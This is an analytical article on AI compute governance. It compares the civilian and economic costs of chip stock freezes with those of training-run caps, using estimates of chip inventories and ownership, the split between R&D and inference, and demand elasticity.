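# Chip stock limits and training caps: estimating and comparing their civilian and economic costs

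## What each limit restricts

Limits on AI computing are proposed rules that would restrict the amount of computing, or "compute", used for artificial intelligence. Most proponents expect AI to become dangerous as it grows more capable, and they target hardware because it is scarce, expensive and easy to count, while software costs almost nothing to copy. The two most common proposals are a chip stock limit, which caps the total quantity of AI chips regardless of how they are used, and a training cap, which bans any single training run above a set size but leaves other uses alone.

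The chip limit may burden almost everybody and the training cap only a few companies, though this might not hold if the cap were very strict and the chip limit very loose. This comparison also doesn't show how large either burden is. Estimating that starts with identifying exactly what each rule forbids.

### Chips, training and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge number of multiplications and additions that AI models need. Most AI chips are in data centres, and many users rent them by the hour over the internet. Quantities of AI chips are usually measured in "H100-equivalents", where one H100-equivalent is the quantity of other chips that computes as fast as one Nvidia H100.

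The chips do two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model, or improves an existing one, by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers slightly each time. Inference means running the finished model, such as when someone asks a chatbot a question. It continues after the training run ends, for as long as the model has users.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a machine is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two differ as distance and speed do, but people often confuse them because the abbreviations are similar.

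A small calculation connects them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. With coarser 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast. Real training runs get perhaps half of the rated speed out of a chip, so the two adjustments cancel, and 10^15 FLOP/s per H100 is a fair round figure. For a cluster of 10,000 H100s:

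- 10,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^19 FLOP/s
- 10^25 FLOP ÷ 10^19 FLOP/s = 10^6 seconds, a little under twelve days

The same run takes about four months with 1,000 chips and twenty years with 16. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP. It also projects that runs ten thousand times larger will be feasible by the end of the decade.

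### Chip stock limits

A chip stock limit caps the AI chip capacity that the world, a country or an owner may produce or hold. Some versions limit production. For example, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chip-producing countries agree on quotas and license their manufacturers to fill them, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs.

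A quota limits how many new chips are made each year, and the stock adjusts only with a delay. If chips last five years and factories may make four million a year, the stock settles at twenty million. If production then stops altogether, the stock shrinks by about four million chips a year until none are left. A production halt is therefore much harsher than a freeze, which holds the stock constant.

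Scher and colleagues consider both limiting and banning the production of new AI chips. Their draft treaty lets its governing council, at first the United States and China, limit yearly production so that owners can replace ageing chips and expand modestly but cannot build up a stockpile. They include an outright ban only as a fallback if inspectors cannot track new chips or stop smuggling. A ban would make diversion less likely, but would lose the value the chips could have produced outside AI research and development. The draft lets production continue because that value is large, but gives no figure for it.

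Another version limits how many chips a company or country may own, wherever they come from. In 2025, the United States planned and then dropped limits of this type on national chip imports.

The most drastic version of a stock limit removes some existing chips. Scher and colleagues discuss scrapping today's chips and chip factories, after which a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it to keep existing AI services running.

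The clearest proposal for a cut comes from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, prefers to rely on legal liability for the harm that AI does. If that proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, to gain time. This would not require destroying any hardware. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives weekly signatures from three major international bodies. Consumer devices would be exempt.

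The signatures would be the same for every machine, so there would be no practical way to authorise one and not another. Buterin counts this as a merit because it would block quiet exemptions for armies. It also means that the cost of using the switch would include shutting down hospitals' machines along with those of AI laboratories. He argues that the switch would do developers little harm until someone used it.

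Even a severe stock limit need not prevent large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. A 99 percent cut would leave about 200,000. If those were no faster than H100s and a single owner held them all, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take about fourteen hours. The cut would make the run expensive, however, because it would compete with every other use for the remaining chips. In Buterin's scheme, the remainder would be largely scattered consumer hardware, which is much harder to pool.

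### Training caps

A training cap bans any single training run that uses more than a set number of FLOP. Deciding which operations count toward that number is complicated.

Scher and colleagues count as training any process that optimises a model's internal numbers. This includes pre-training, which is the long first stage, and later refinement such as fine-tuning on special data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They count each operation in full even when the chip uses numbers less precise than 16-bit, so a developer cannot halve the counted size of a run by switching format. Models older than the agreement get a separate allowance of 10^23 FLOP for further training.

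The physicist Anthony Aguirre draws the boundary more widely in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), where he includes the computation used to prepare data. For a "distilled" model, a small one that learns from the outputs of a larger one, he also includes the computation used to train the larger model. He does not count trial models that people look at and discard.

The choice between the wide and narrow counts matters a great deal for civilian costs because distillation is a common way to make cheap models for everyday use. A small model that learned from an over-limit one is legal under the narrow count but over the limit under the wide count, however little compute its own training used.

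A training cap also differs from a FLOP budget, which limits the total operations that one researcher or developer may use in a period. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) calls this budget a "FLOP cap" and describes an allowance that could reset at regular intervals. A company with a FLOP budget must divide it between experiments and training, whereas a company under a training cap can do as many runs as it likes, as long as each stays below the cap.

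Not every threshold bans something. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that total training compute is the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP for this purpose. A developer that crosses it takes on extra duties but can continue training.

### Limits on speed and grouping

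Some proposals limit how many chips may work together or how fast one system may compute, without limiting the total number of chips or the size of a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe rules that cap the number of chips that can communicate during a training run, or that slow the connections between them. Under a limit of 16 chips per group, an owner of 10,000 H100s could keep all of them, in 625 groups, and still serve customers with most models. Large training runs would become impractical, at least with ordinary methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect such limits to become much less effective because Google DeepMind researchers have trained models over connections with about a hundredth of the usual capacity.

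A strict limit of sixteen H100s would restrict civilian use even without a chip shortage. Together, the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a model too big for that could not run, even for inference.

Scher and colleagues propose a less strict limit. Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would stay legal but would have to be in declared facilities where inspectors can check their use. A large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned, but a small owner might have to move its chips into someone else's building and use them remotely.

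Speed ceilings can also back up a training cap. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues to bring all frontier AI development under one international body, combines a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP with a ceiling of 10^19 FLOP/s, according to thresholds collected by Koopmanschap and Barten. A machine running nonstop at that ceiling would take about three years to reach the banned size. Aguirre's ceiling of 10^20 FLOP/s also limits inference, because it applies to the speed at which an AI system produces its outputs. It corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100s running one system.

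| Proposal | Ban on training above | Approval, licence or report above | Limits on speed or grouping | Chip production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of older models | 10^22 FLOP | Monitored sites for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Tracking of all new AI chips; optional yearly limits |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | Limits on links between chips, as one option | Quotas and licences |
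| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence above 10^17 | No cap |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; report above 10^18 | No cap |

Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite, but they do not argue for it. Koopmanschap and Barten list it as a ban, which is probably a fair reading of the paper, since Koopmanschap worked on both.

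The thresholds of the strictest and loosest bans in the table differ by a factor of a thousand. The 10^24 FLOP limit is below the roughly 3×10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025. Aguirre set the 10^27 limit above the training compute of every model that existed when he wrote. An estimate of a training cap's cost therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

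The proposals also differ on whether to cap chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including some that specify no thresholds, and found production caps only in those by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues. Aguirre, by contrast, expects that under his caps smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialised hardware and only a few large companies would face requirements. This is the favourable case for a training cap, but Aguirre is an advocate and gives no estimate to support it.

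### Two example limits

Since the proposals vary so much, an estimate needs fixed examples. The example chip freeze holds world AI chip capacity at its mid-2026 level. Owners may replace worn-out chips and use their chips for any purpose. The freeze counts capacity in H100-equivalents, so a new chip four times as fast as an H100 takes the place of four worn-out H100s. The freeze resembles the optional production limit in Scher and colleagues, but without the modest expansion that limit allows.

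The example training cap bars anyone from training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, including later training stages, and leaves all other use unrestricted. The limit is about half the computation used to train GPT-4. Models already above it when the cap begins may stay in service but cannot be trained further, because their earlier training counts towards the total. Computation by other models, such as a larger one that supplies training data, does not count. This narrow reading lowers the cap's costs compared with Aguirre's tally.

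Either limit imposes a cost only where it stops somebody from doing what they would otherwise have done. Inspections and paperwork are a separate cost, which can fall on people whom the limit never stops. On its first day the freeze stops almost nobody, because it leaves existing chips in place. The cost grows as capacity falls behind what it would have been. If capacity would otherwise have doubled in a year, then after that year users have half of what they would have had, and after a second doubling they have a quarter. The size of that cost depends on what the missing chips would have been used for.

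The timing is different for the training cap, which immediately restricts any developer with a run above the cap under way or in preparation. It does not restrict a company whose largest run is 10^24 FLOP, but it may affect that company later if the company had planned to build its products on a better model that the cap prevents.

An analyst first identifies who uses AI chips and for what, which shows where each limit would bind. The next step is to estimate the cost of each limit separately, counting higher prices and lost projects for the freeze, and forgone models and slower progress for the cap. The analyst can then compare the two limits, but has to do so at equal strictness, or the result will reflect only the thresholds chosen. The last step is to work out who would organise against each limit, which depends on how the costs are spread as well as how large they are.

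## Taking inventory: who uses AI chips, and for what

Chip makers do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell, and cloud companies reveal even less about who uses them, so any inventory has to rely on estimates. Most public estimates come from Epoch AI.

### The size of the stock

By the end of 2025, the industry had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centres need time to install them. With a three-month delay, about 16 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and with a six-month delay, about 12 million. Counting all sold chips as running would therefore overstate the working stock by at least a quarter.

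The example chip freeze needs a figure for mid-2026, and Epoch AI's estimates imply one:

- sold by mid-2025: about 12 million H100-equivalents
- growth over the following year, from Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running collection of its findings: 2.6-fold
- sold by mid-2026: 12 million × 2.6 ≈ 31 million

A second calculation gives the same total. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4 million, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the first two quarters of 2026 add roughly 5 million and 6.3 million, bringing the total to 31 million. Both calculations use the same sales data, so their agreement only checks the arithmetic.

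Assuming the same installation delays, 20 to 25 million H100-equivalents were running in mid-2026. If the freeze counts delivered chips, usable capacity would keep rising for a few months while owners install the last deliveries. If it counts only running chips, several million chips that owners have already paid for would stay uninstalled. Counting delivered chips is more workable because sales records cover them.

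The freeze would cost much less if the boom in AI chips was about to end anyway. Without the freeze, the stock would reach about 78 million by mid-2027 if sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and the freeze would leave 40 percent of that. If sales held at their mid-2026 pace, the stock would reach about 56 million and the freeze would leave 55 percent. Growth has already slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Money may become the tighter constraint, as spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

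### How good the count is

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, covers the largest designers of AI chips, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. For Nvidia, the biggest seller, the researchers split the company's published AI computing revenue among chip models, using remarks to investors, and divide each part by an estimated average price. For Google's chips, they work from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them.

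Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the method. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the H100 and the closely related H200, which implies 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the total at 4 million chips sold for $100 billion, excluding China. For the next generation, Blackwell, Epoch AI's model gives about 2.5 million chips through October 2025, roughly 15 percent below the 3 million Huang reported.

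Errors of that size matter little for a world total. Estimates for a single chip model in a single quarter are much less precise, and most of their 90 percent ranges span a factor of two. Amazon's chips are the least certain, because the evidence on them is mostly indirect. Totals can also be wrong because of ordinary mistakes. In April 2026 Epoch AI removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent, from its ownership total after failing to subtract Oracle's chips from a residual category. The sales database also doesn't account for the retirement of old chips, but with growth this fast they make up little of the total.

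H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak arithmetic speed, but inference often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, a chip it designed for China under US export rules, has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the H200, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that it may beat the H100 at serving users. Newer chips have also improved more at inference than in arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, the world's arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold. An owner under the example chip freeze could therefore serve more customers by swapping old chips for new ones with the same H100-equivalent rating, so the freeze would restrict inference less than its limit in H100-equivalents suggests.

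### Who owns the chips

Five American "hyperscalers", companies with very large data centres, own most of the stock. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter of the stock, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly in chips it designed itself.

These shares are less certain than the world total. Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, then divides that half among them using analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. Adding Google's and Amazon's own chips raises the group's share from about half of Nvidia's sales to 71 percent of the world total.

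Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. A separate Epoch AI study put the smuggled stock at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median raises China's share to about 9 percent. This fits well with Epoch AI's estimate, from customs records, that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including Chinese-made chips.

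The public data does not assign about a sixth of the stock to a named owner. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the 20.2 million into 15.7 million traced to named companies, 1.12 million attributed to China, and 3.36 million in a remainder that mixes small known firms with unknown ones. They describe these as numbers of chips, but the shares match Epoch AI's figures in H100-equivalents, so analysts should read them that way. The remainder matters for any limit on holdings per owner because a quota cannot be enforced on an unknown owner.

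### Who uses them

The company that owns an AI chip is not always the one using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta run their own AI laboratories alongside their other businesses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, were using at the end of 2025. One of the five is SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, formerly called xAI.

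| Developer | Compute in use, H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Public evidence on R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | About half in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | None found |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Most, in the first half of 2026 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | None found |
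| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | None found |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38 percent of the running stock if 16 million were running and 51 percent if 12 million were. Epoch AI judges that the five probably had less than half.

Hyperscalers rent some of the remaining chips to outside customers and use others to choose which posts and advertisements people see. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates put Meta's split between such recommendation systems and frontier AI at roughly half and half in mid-2025. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Other chips are used by smaller AI developers and for image and video generation, robotics and biology. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that governments and universities held under 20 percent of AI supercomputer capacity in 2025, while industry's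 share had doubled since 2019 to 80 percent.

Ordinary businesses are the hardest group to measure. One online analysis, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are on the open rental market. Small AI developers and Chinese firms rent from the same pool, so 9 million is at best a ceiling on what ordinary companies rent directly. Many companies rent no chips and instead pay for ChatGPT or Claude, so the table counts their use in the developers' totals.

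The baseline is also changing. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of running compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that they would have about 80 percent within five years if their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's. The table is already out of date for Anthropic and SpaceXAI, because in 2026 SpaceXAI rented Anthropic a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

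### R&D and service to customers

A developer's R&D compute is what it uses for experiments, data generation and training. The rest serves customers. The best evidence on this split is the prospectus Anthropic published in October 2026 for its share offering. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, mostly on R&D (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Serving customers is estimated to have taken less than a third of that, or under $3 billion. If nearly all of the remainder is R&D, the R&D share is about 70 percent.

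Anthropic's spending on compute is growing quickly. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts it at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, against revenue of $11.6 billion, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Most of its long-term compute contracts cover capacity that is not yet running, which a count of today's chips should exclude.

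Anthropic's split is a poor guide to other developers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, and differences in accounting make the two companies look more alike than they are. Anthropic pays for the chips on which Amazon and Google serve Claude to their own cloud customers, so its figures include them, whereas OpenAI's exclude the chips on which Microsoft served OpenAI's models, which OpenAI did not pay for. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts those chips at up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. At that upper limit, counting them all as inference lowers OpenAI's R&D share from 50 to 40 percent. OpenAI has around a billion users, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two companies.

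The split describes worldwide chip use even less well. If 70 percent of all running chips were used for R&D, that would be about 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly twice what the five frontier developers used for all purposes. Applying R&D shares of 50 to 70 percent to those five gives 3 to 4.3 million, or about a fifth to a quarter of the 16 million running worldwide.

AI developers use inference for research and development as well as for serving customers. They run finished models to test them and to write training data for new ones. Reinforcement learning also consists largely of a model producing attempts for a program to score. Researchers now hand much of their programming to AI agents too, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on such agents for its own researchers has recently doubled about every month. An analyst who sorted chips by type of calculation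 would count all of this as service to the public, and would then overstate what customers lose when compute becomes scarce.

### Final training runs

Developers usually spend only a small part of their R&D compute on the final training run, the one that produces a released model. The common claim that the share is about a tenth comes from Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of released models. The claim rested on that one company for a year, until *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) added two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had disclosed their R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

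Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each final training run by dividing its FLOP by the speed a chip achieves in practice, which gives chip-hours, and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Without a family of video models whose training compute is poorly known, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12 percent.

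These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final training runs do, so final runs probably make up more than a tenth of the FLOP. Spending is still the better measure for estimating the cost of a limit, because rent depends on how many hours a project occupies a chip.

The same formula prices a run at the limit of the example training cap. With Denain and Wu's 16-bit chip speed, a quarter of that speed achieved in practice and a rent of $2 an hour:

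- 10^25 FLOP ÷ (9.89×10^14 FLOP/s × 0.25 × 3,600 s) ≈ 11 million chip-hours
- 11 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $22 million

Other values within their ranges put the cost of a run at the limit between about $12 million and $56 million. MiniMax spent roughly $32 million on all its final runs in the year studied, so the cap would have prevented little or none of its training. OpenAI's $500 million would have paid for more than twenty runs at the limit.

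### What each limit touches

If R&D takes 70 percent of a developer's compute and final runs take a tenth of that, the training cap directly affects 0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent of the developer's chips. OpenAI's 2024 figures alone give about the same result, since final runs took $500 million of its $6.8 billion in cloud spending, a little over 7 percent. The share falls to 5 percent if R&D takes half of compute, as at OpenAI in 2025, and rises to 16 percent with MiniMax's higher share of final runs. Across the five frontier developers, 7 percent comes to about 430,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 3 percent of the chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. A stock limit covers every chip, including those used for advertising or protein folding.

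The 7 percent could be too high, because some final runs use less than 10^25 FLOP and the cap does not affect them. It could also be too low, because Denain and Wu count only released models as final runs, whereas the cap applies to any model. A company that spends billions on research can afford many experimental models above the limit at $22 million a run, and their cost is counted in the other nine tenths of R&D.

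If the cap forbids a training run, the developer can move the chips to smaller runs or to customers, so it loses only the difference in value between the two uses.

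## What a chip limit does to the price of cloud AI

Under the example chip freeze, by contrast, nobody makes the chips that new users would have needed, so some users have to go without. Which users go without depends largely on the hourly rent, because most companies either rent AI chips from a cloud provider or buy an AI service from a company that does.

### From a fixed stock to a higher rent

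The freeze starts to matter when new customers arrive and old ones want more. Cloud companies cannot buy more chips to meet this demand, as they would without the limit. Customers then want more chip-hours than are available, so owners raise the rent until enough customers drop out.

When a chip limit raises the rental price of computing, users drop out if an hour of computing is worth less to them than the new price. These may be existing users rather than newcomers, because a freeze preserves the total amount of computing but doesn't reserve a share for anyone. For example, a drug company that discovers a use for AI in 2027 may outbid a shop that has used AI to write its product descriptions since 2025.

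How far the rent has to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use falls when the price rises by one percent. At an elasticity of 2, for example, a one percent rise cuts use by two percent. When the elasticity is above 1, total spending rises as the price falls, which *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) proves for a market in AI computing.

Suppose a chip-hour costs $1.50 to provide and the freeze pushes the rent to $2.50. The extra dollar that the user pays the owner is scarcity rent, the added income that owners receive because a limit has made their good scarce. A user who would have paid up to $2 goes without and loses 50 cents' worth of benefit, which nobody gains. The sum of all such losses is the deadweight loss.

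### The freeze after one year

If chip sales keep growing at their recent pace, the freeze leaves the world with about 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2027 instead of about 78 million, or 40 percent. Put differently, demand at a constant price has grown 2.5-fold and the stock has not grown at all. Set both the price and the quantity without the freeze to 1, and let the elasticity, e, be the same at every price. Demand is then q = P^(−e), and the most that anyone will pay for the unit at position q is q^(−1/e). At q = 0.4:

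- price: 0.4^(−1/e) = 2.5^(1/e)
- scarcity rent: 0.4 × (2.5^(1/e) − 1)
- deadweight loss: ∫ (q^(−1/e) − 1) dq, from q = 0.4 to q = 1

For each use that drops out, the integral adds what the user would have paid minus what the computing would have cost. For e = 1.5 it comes to 3 × (1 − 0.4^(1/3)) − 0.6 = 0.79 − 0.60 = 0.19. For e = 1 it is ln 2.5 − 0.6 = 0.32.

| Elasticity | Price, as a multiple of the price without the freeze | Scarcity rent, share of spending without the freeze | Deadweight loss, share of spending without the freeze |
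|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 210% | 90% |
| 0.8 | 3.14 | 86% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.50 | 60% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 1.84 | 34% | 19% |
| 2.5 | 1.44 | 18% | 10% |

Renting 78 million H100-equivalents around the clock would cost roughly $1 trillion a year at $1.50 an hour each, the low end of the rents that Denain and Wu used. At an elasticity of 1.5, the freeze would then destroy about $190 billion of value a year and move about $340 billion a year from users to whoever holds the chips. Users bear both losses, which together exceed half of what they would have spent without the freeze.

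The calculation assumes competitive supply, meaning that without the freeze anyone can add chips at the same cost per hour, and that under the freeze no owner holds chips back to raise the rent. The second assumption may not hold, since five companies own 71 percent of the stock. If demand is inelastic, a large owner could earn more by renting out fewer chips, and the losses would then exceed those in the table.

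The result also depends heavily on the growth assumption. If chip sales hold at their mid-2026 pace, the freeze leaves 55 percent of the stock that would otherwise exist, instead of 40 percent. At an elasticity of 1.5, the price then rises by 49 percent instead of 84, and the deadweight loss halves to 9 percent. Because of installation delays, the gap in running chips reaches the full 60 percent only after fifteen to eighteen months, not one year.

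### What the elasticity probably is

There seems to be no published estimate of the price elasticity of demand for the chips themselves. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, looked for an elasticity for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that AI chips mostly do, and found none. They collected the closest available estimates, all from ordinary cloud computing: 1.2 for Amazon's cloud in 2013 and, in more recent work, 0.63 to 0.94 across groups of rented machines and about 0.5 in a market with both on-demand and cheaper interruptible machines. The 2013 figure comes from Jiang, Lee and Zomaya's *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, which also found that buyers and renters of whole servers hardly respond to price.

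Evidence on AI services themselves comes mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They pay by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared the prices and token volumes of different providers selling the same open-source model on the same day, and estimated an elasticity of 1.11. But a customer who switches to a cheaper provider of the same model is still using AI, so Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. The whole-market figure is the relevant one for a freeze, which raises every provider's costs at once. In *Tokens Aren't Fungible*, the blogger whoisnnamdi also estimated an elasticity of almost exactly 1, and found that price explained only 18 percent of the variation in a model's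 token volume.

A sale in the summer of 2026 is weak evidence for a much higher elasticity. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use of OpenAI's Terra model rose 5.6-fold during a discount that reached 60 percent, and use of the smaller Luna rose 13.8-fold during one that reached 90 percent. Taken at face value, these increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 and 1.1. But both models had been on the market for less than three weeks, so some of the growth would have come anyway. Daily use was also 1.38 times as high after the sale as during it, which price alone cannot explain, though part of the price cut was permanent. Three quarters of the market share the two models gained came from other companies' models. Those rivals' token counts still rose gently over the same weeks, so the sale may also have brought in some new use. The data do not show how much of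 the growth was new use and how much was switching.

Compute is also only part of the cost of an AI service. At Anthropic it came to 48 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If a one percent rise in chip rents raises the price of AI services by about 0.48 percent, and the elasticity of customer demand is 1.1, use falls by only about 0.53 percent. As a rule, demand for an input is less elastic than demand for the product made from it. But substitution makes demand for compute more elastic, since a company facing high rents can switch to smaller models or write shorter prompts.

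Users differ widely from the average in how strongly they respond to price. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues, without measurements, that independent developers respond most, followed by consumer chat services and then business software, while uses such as medical diagnosis or driverless cars hardly respond at all. As the last two groups make up more of demand, the same shortage raises prices more.

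For the first year of a freeze, an elasticity of about 1 has better support than 1.5, and even 1 may be too high. At an elasticity of 1, the price would be two and a half times as high as without the freeze, and the deadweight loss would be around a third of the spending that would have occurred. Higher elasticities become more plausible over several years. Demirer and colleagues point out that firms take time to decide whether to use AI at all, which short-run estimates miss.

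### Better models and ageing chips

More efficient models get more answers out of the same chips, which is the main reason to expect a freeze to hurt less than the table suggests. But most of the improvement in efficiency would have happened without the freeze, so only the extra improvement caused by the shortage reduces the freeze's effect on price. If that extra improvement multiplies the answers per chip by g, the price of an answer rises by a factor of (2.5/g)^(1/e).

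OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports that its own model, under human direction, helped cut serving costs by 20 percent and made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. If the two gains do not overlap, they yield about 1.44 times as many answers per chip. A further gain of that size, beyond what would have happened anyway, would reduce the price rise at e = 1.5 from 84 to about 45 percent. Bornstein and Bedi (*AI Cap-and-Trade*, 2026) believe that scarcity does prompt such efficiency work, and cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that built unusually economical models under US chip export controls.

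When the elasticity is above 1, some of the benefit goes to the owners of a fixed stock of chips, because each improvement makes a chip-hour more valuable and they can charge more for it. With g = 2 and e = 1.5, an answer costs only 16 percent more than it would have without the freeze, but the improvement raises the rent on a chip from 1.84 to 2.3 times its level without the freeze.

Customers who are content with today's quality might never notice the freeze. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years. Over 2025, though, the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models. The price of AI services also depends on more than computing cost. OpenAI cut Luna's list price by about 80 percent in July 2026 and credited efficiency, but Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*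 (2026) notes that the company was also under pressure from cheaper Chinese models.

Banning the replacement of worn-out chips would make the freeze harsher, but only after a long delay. About 19 of the 31 million H100-equivalents went on sale in the year before mid-2026. If a chip lasts five years, the ban would have little effect until 2029, but the stock would fall to 19 million by mid-2030 and to zero by mid-2031. At an elasticity of 1, the fall from 31 to 19 million would by itself raise the rent by about a further 60 percent. The five-year life is more a convention than a physical limit, and high rents would encourage owners to keep old hardware running.

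### The shortage of 2026

For most of 2026, demand for AI computing exceeded supply. Tunguz, in *What If GPU Prices Double*, reports that Alphabet's chief executive called the company supply constrained and that Amazon's expected not to meet demand in 2026 or 2027. Both men sell computing and have reason to describe demand as strong, but rents support their claims up to the autumn. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, reported in September that the hourly rent for an H100 had risen 22 percent in a month, from $2.69 to $3.28, on one trading platform. Old chips normally get cheaper when better ones come out, but the rent for the H100, which dates from 2022, rose because companies that could not get Nvidia's newer chips took it instead.

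The size of that rise should be read with caution, because rents on the same platform had swung between the mid-$2 range and above $3 within thirty days. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives an October average of $2.74 for actual transactions and a median advertised price of $3.53. That gap is larger than the September rise, so an analyst who tracks a freeze by its effect on rents should use the same index throughout.

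Price alone did not determine who got scarce chips. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), a Chinese business report, says that the large AI laboratories and hyperscalers, which had easier access to finance, leased almost all new capacity on contracts of up to five years. Trade in leases shorter than three years nearly stopped. Instead of paying 84 percent more, a small company in that position finds nothing to rent. The same could happen under a freeze, and the commonly quoted short-term rents would then cover only a small part of the market.

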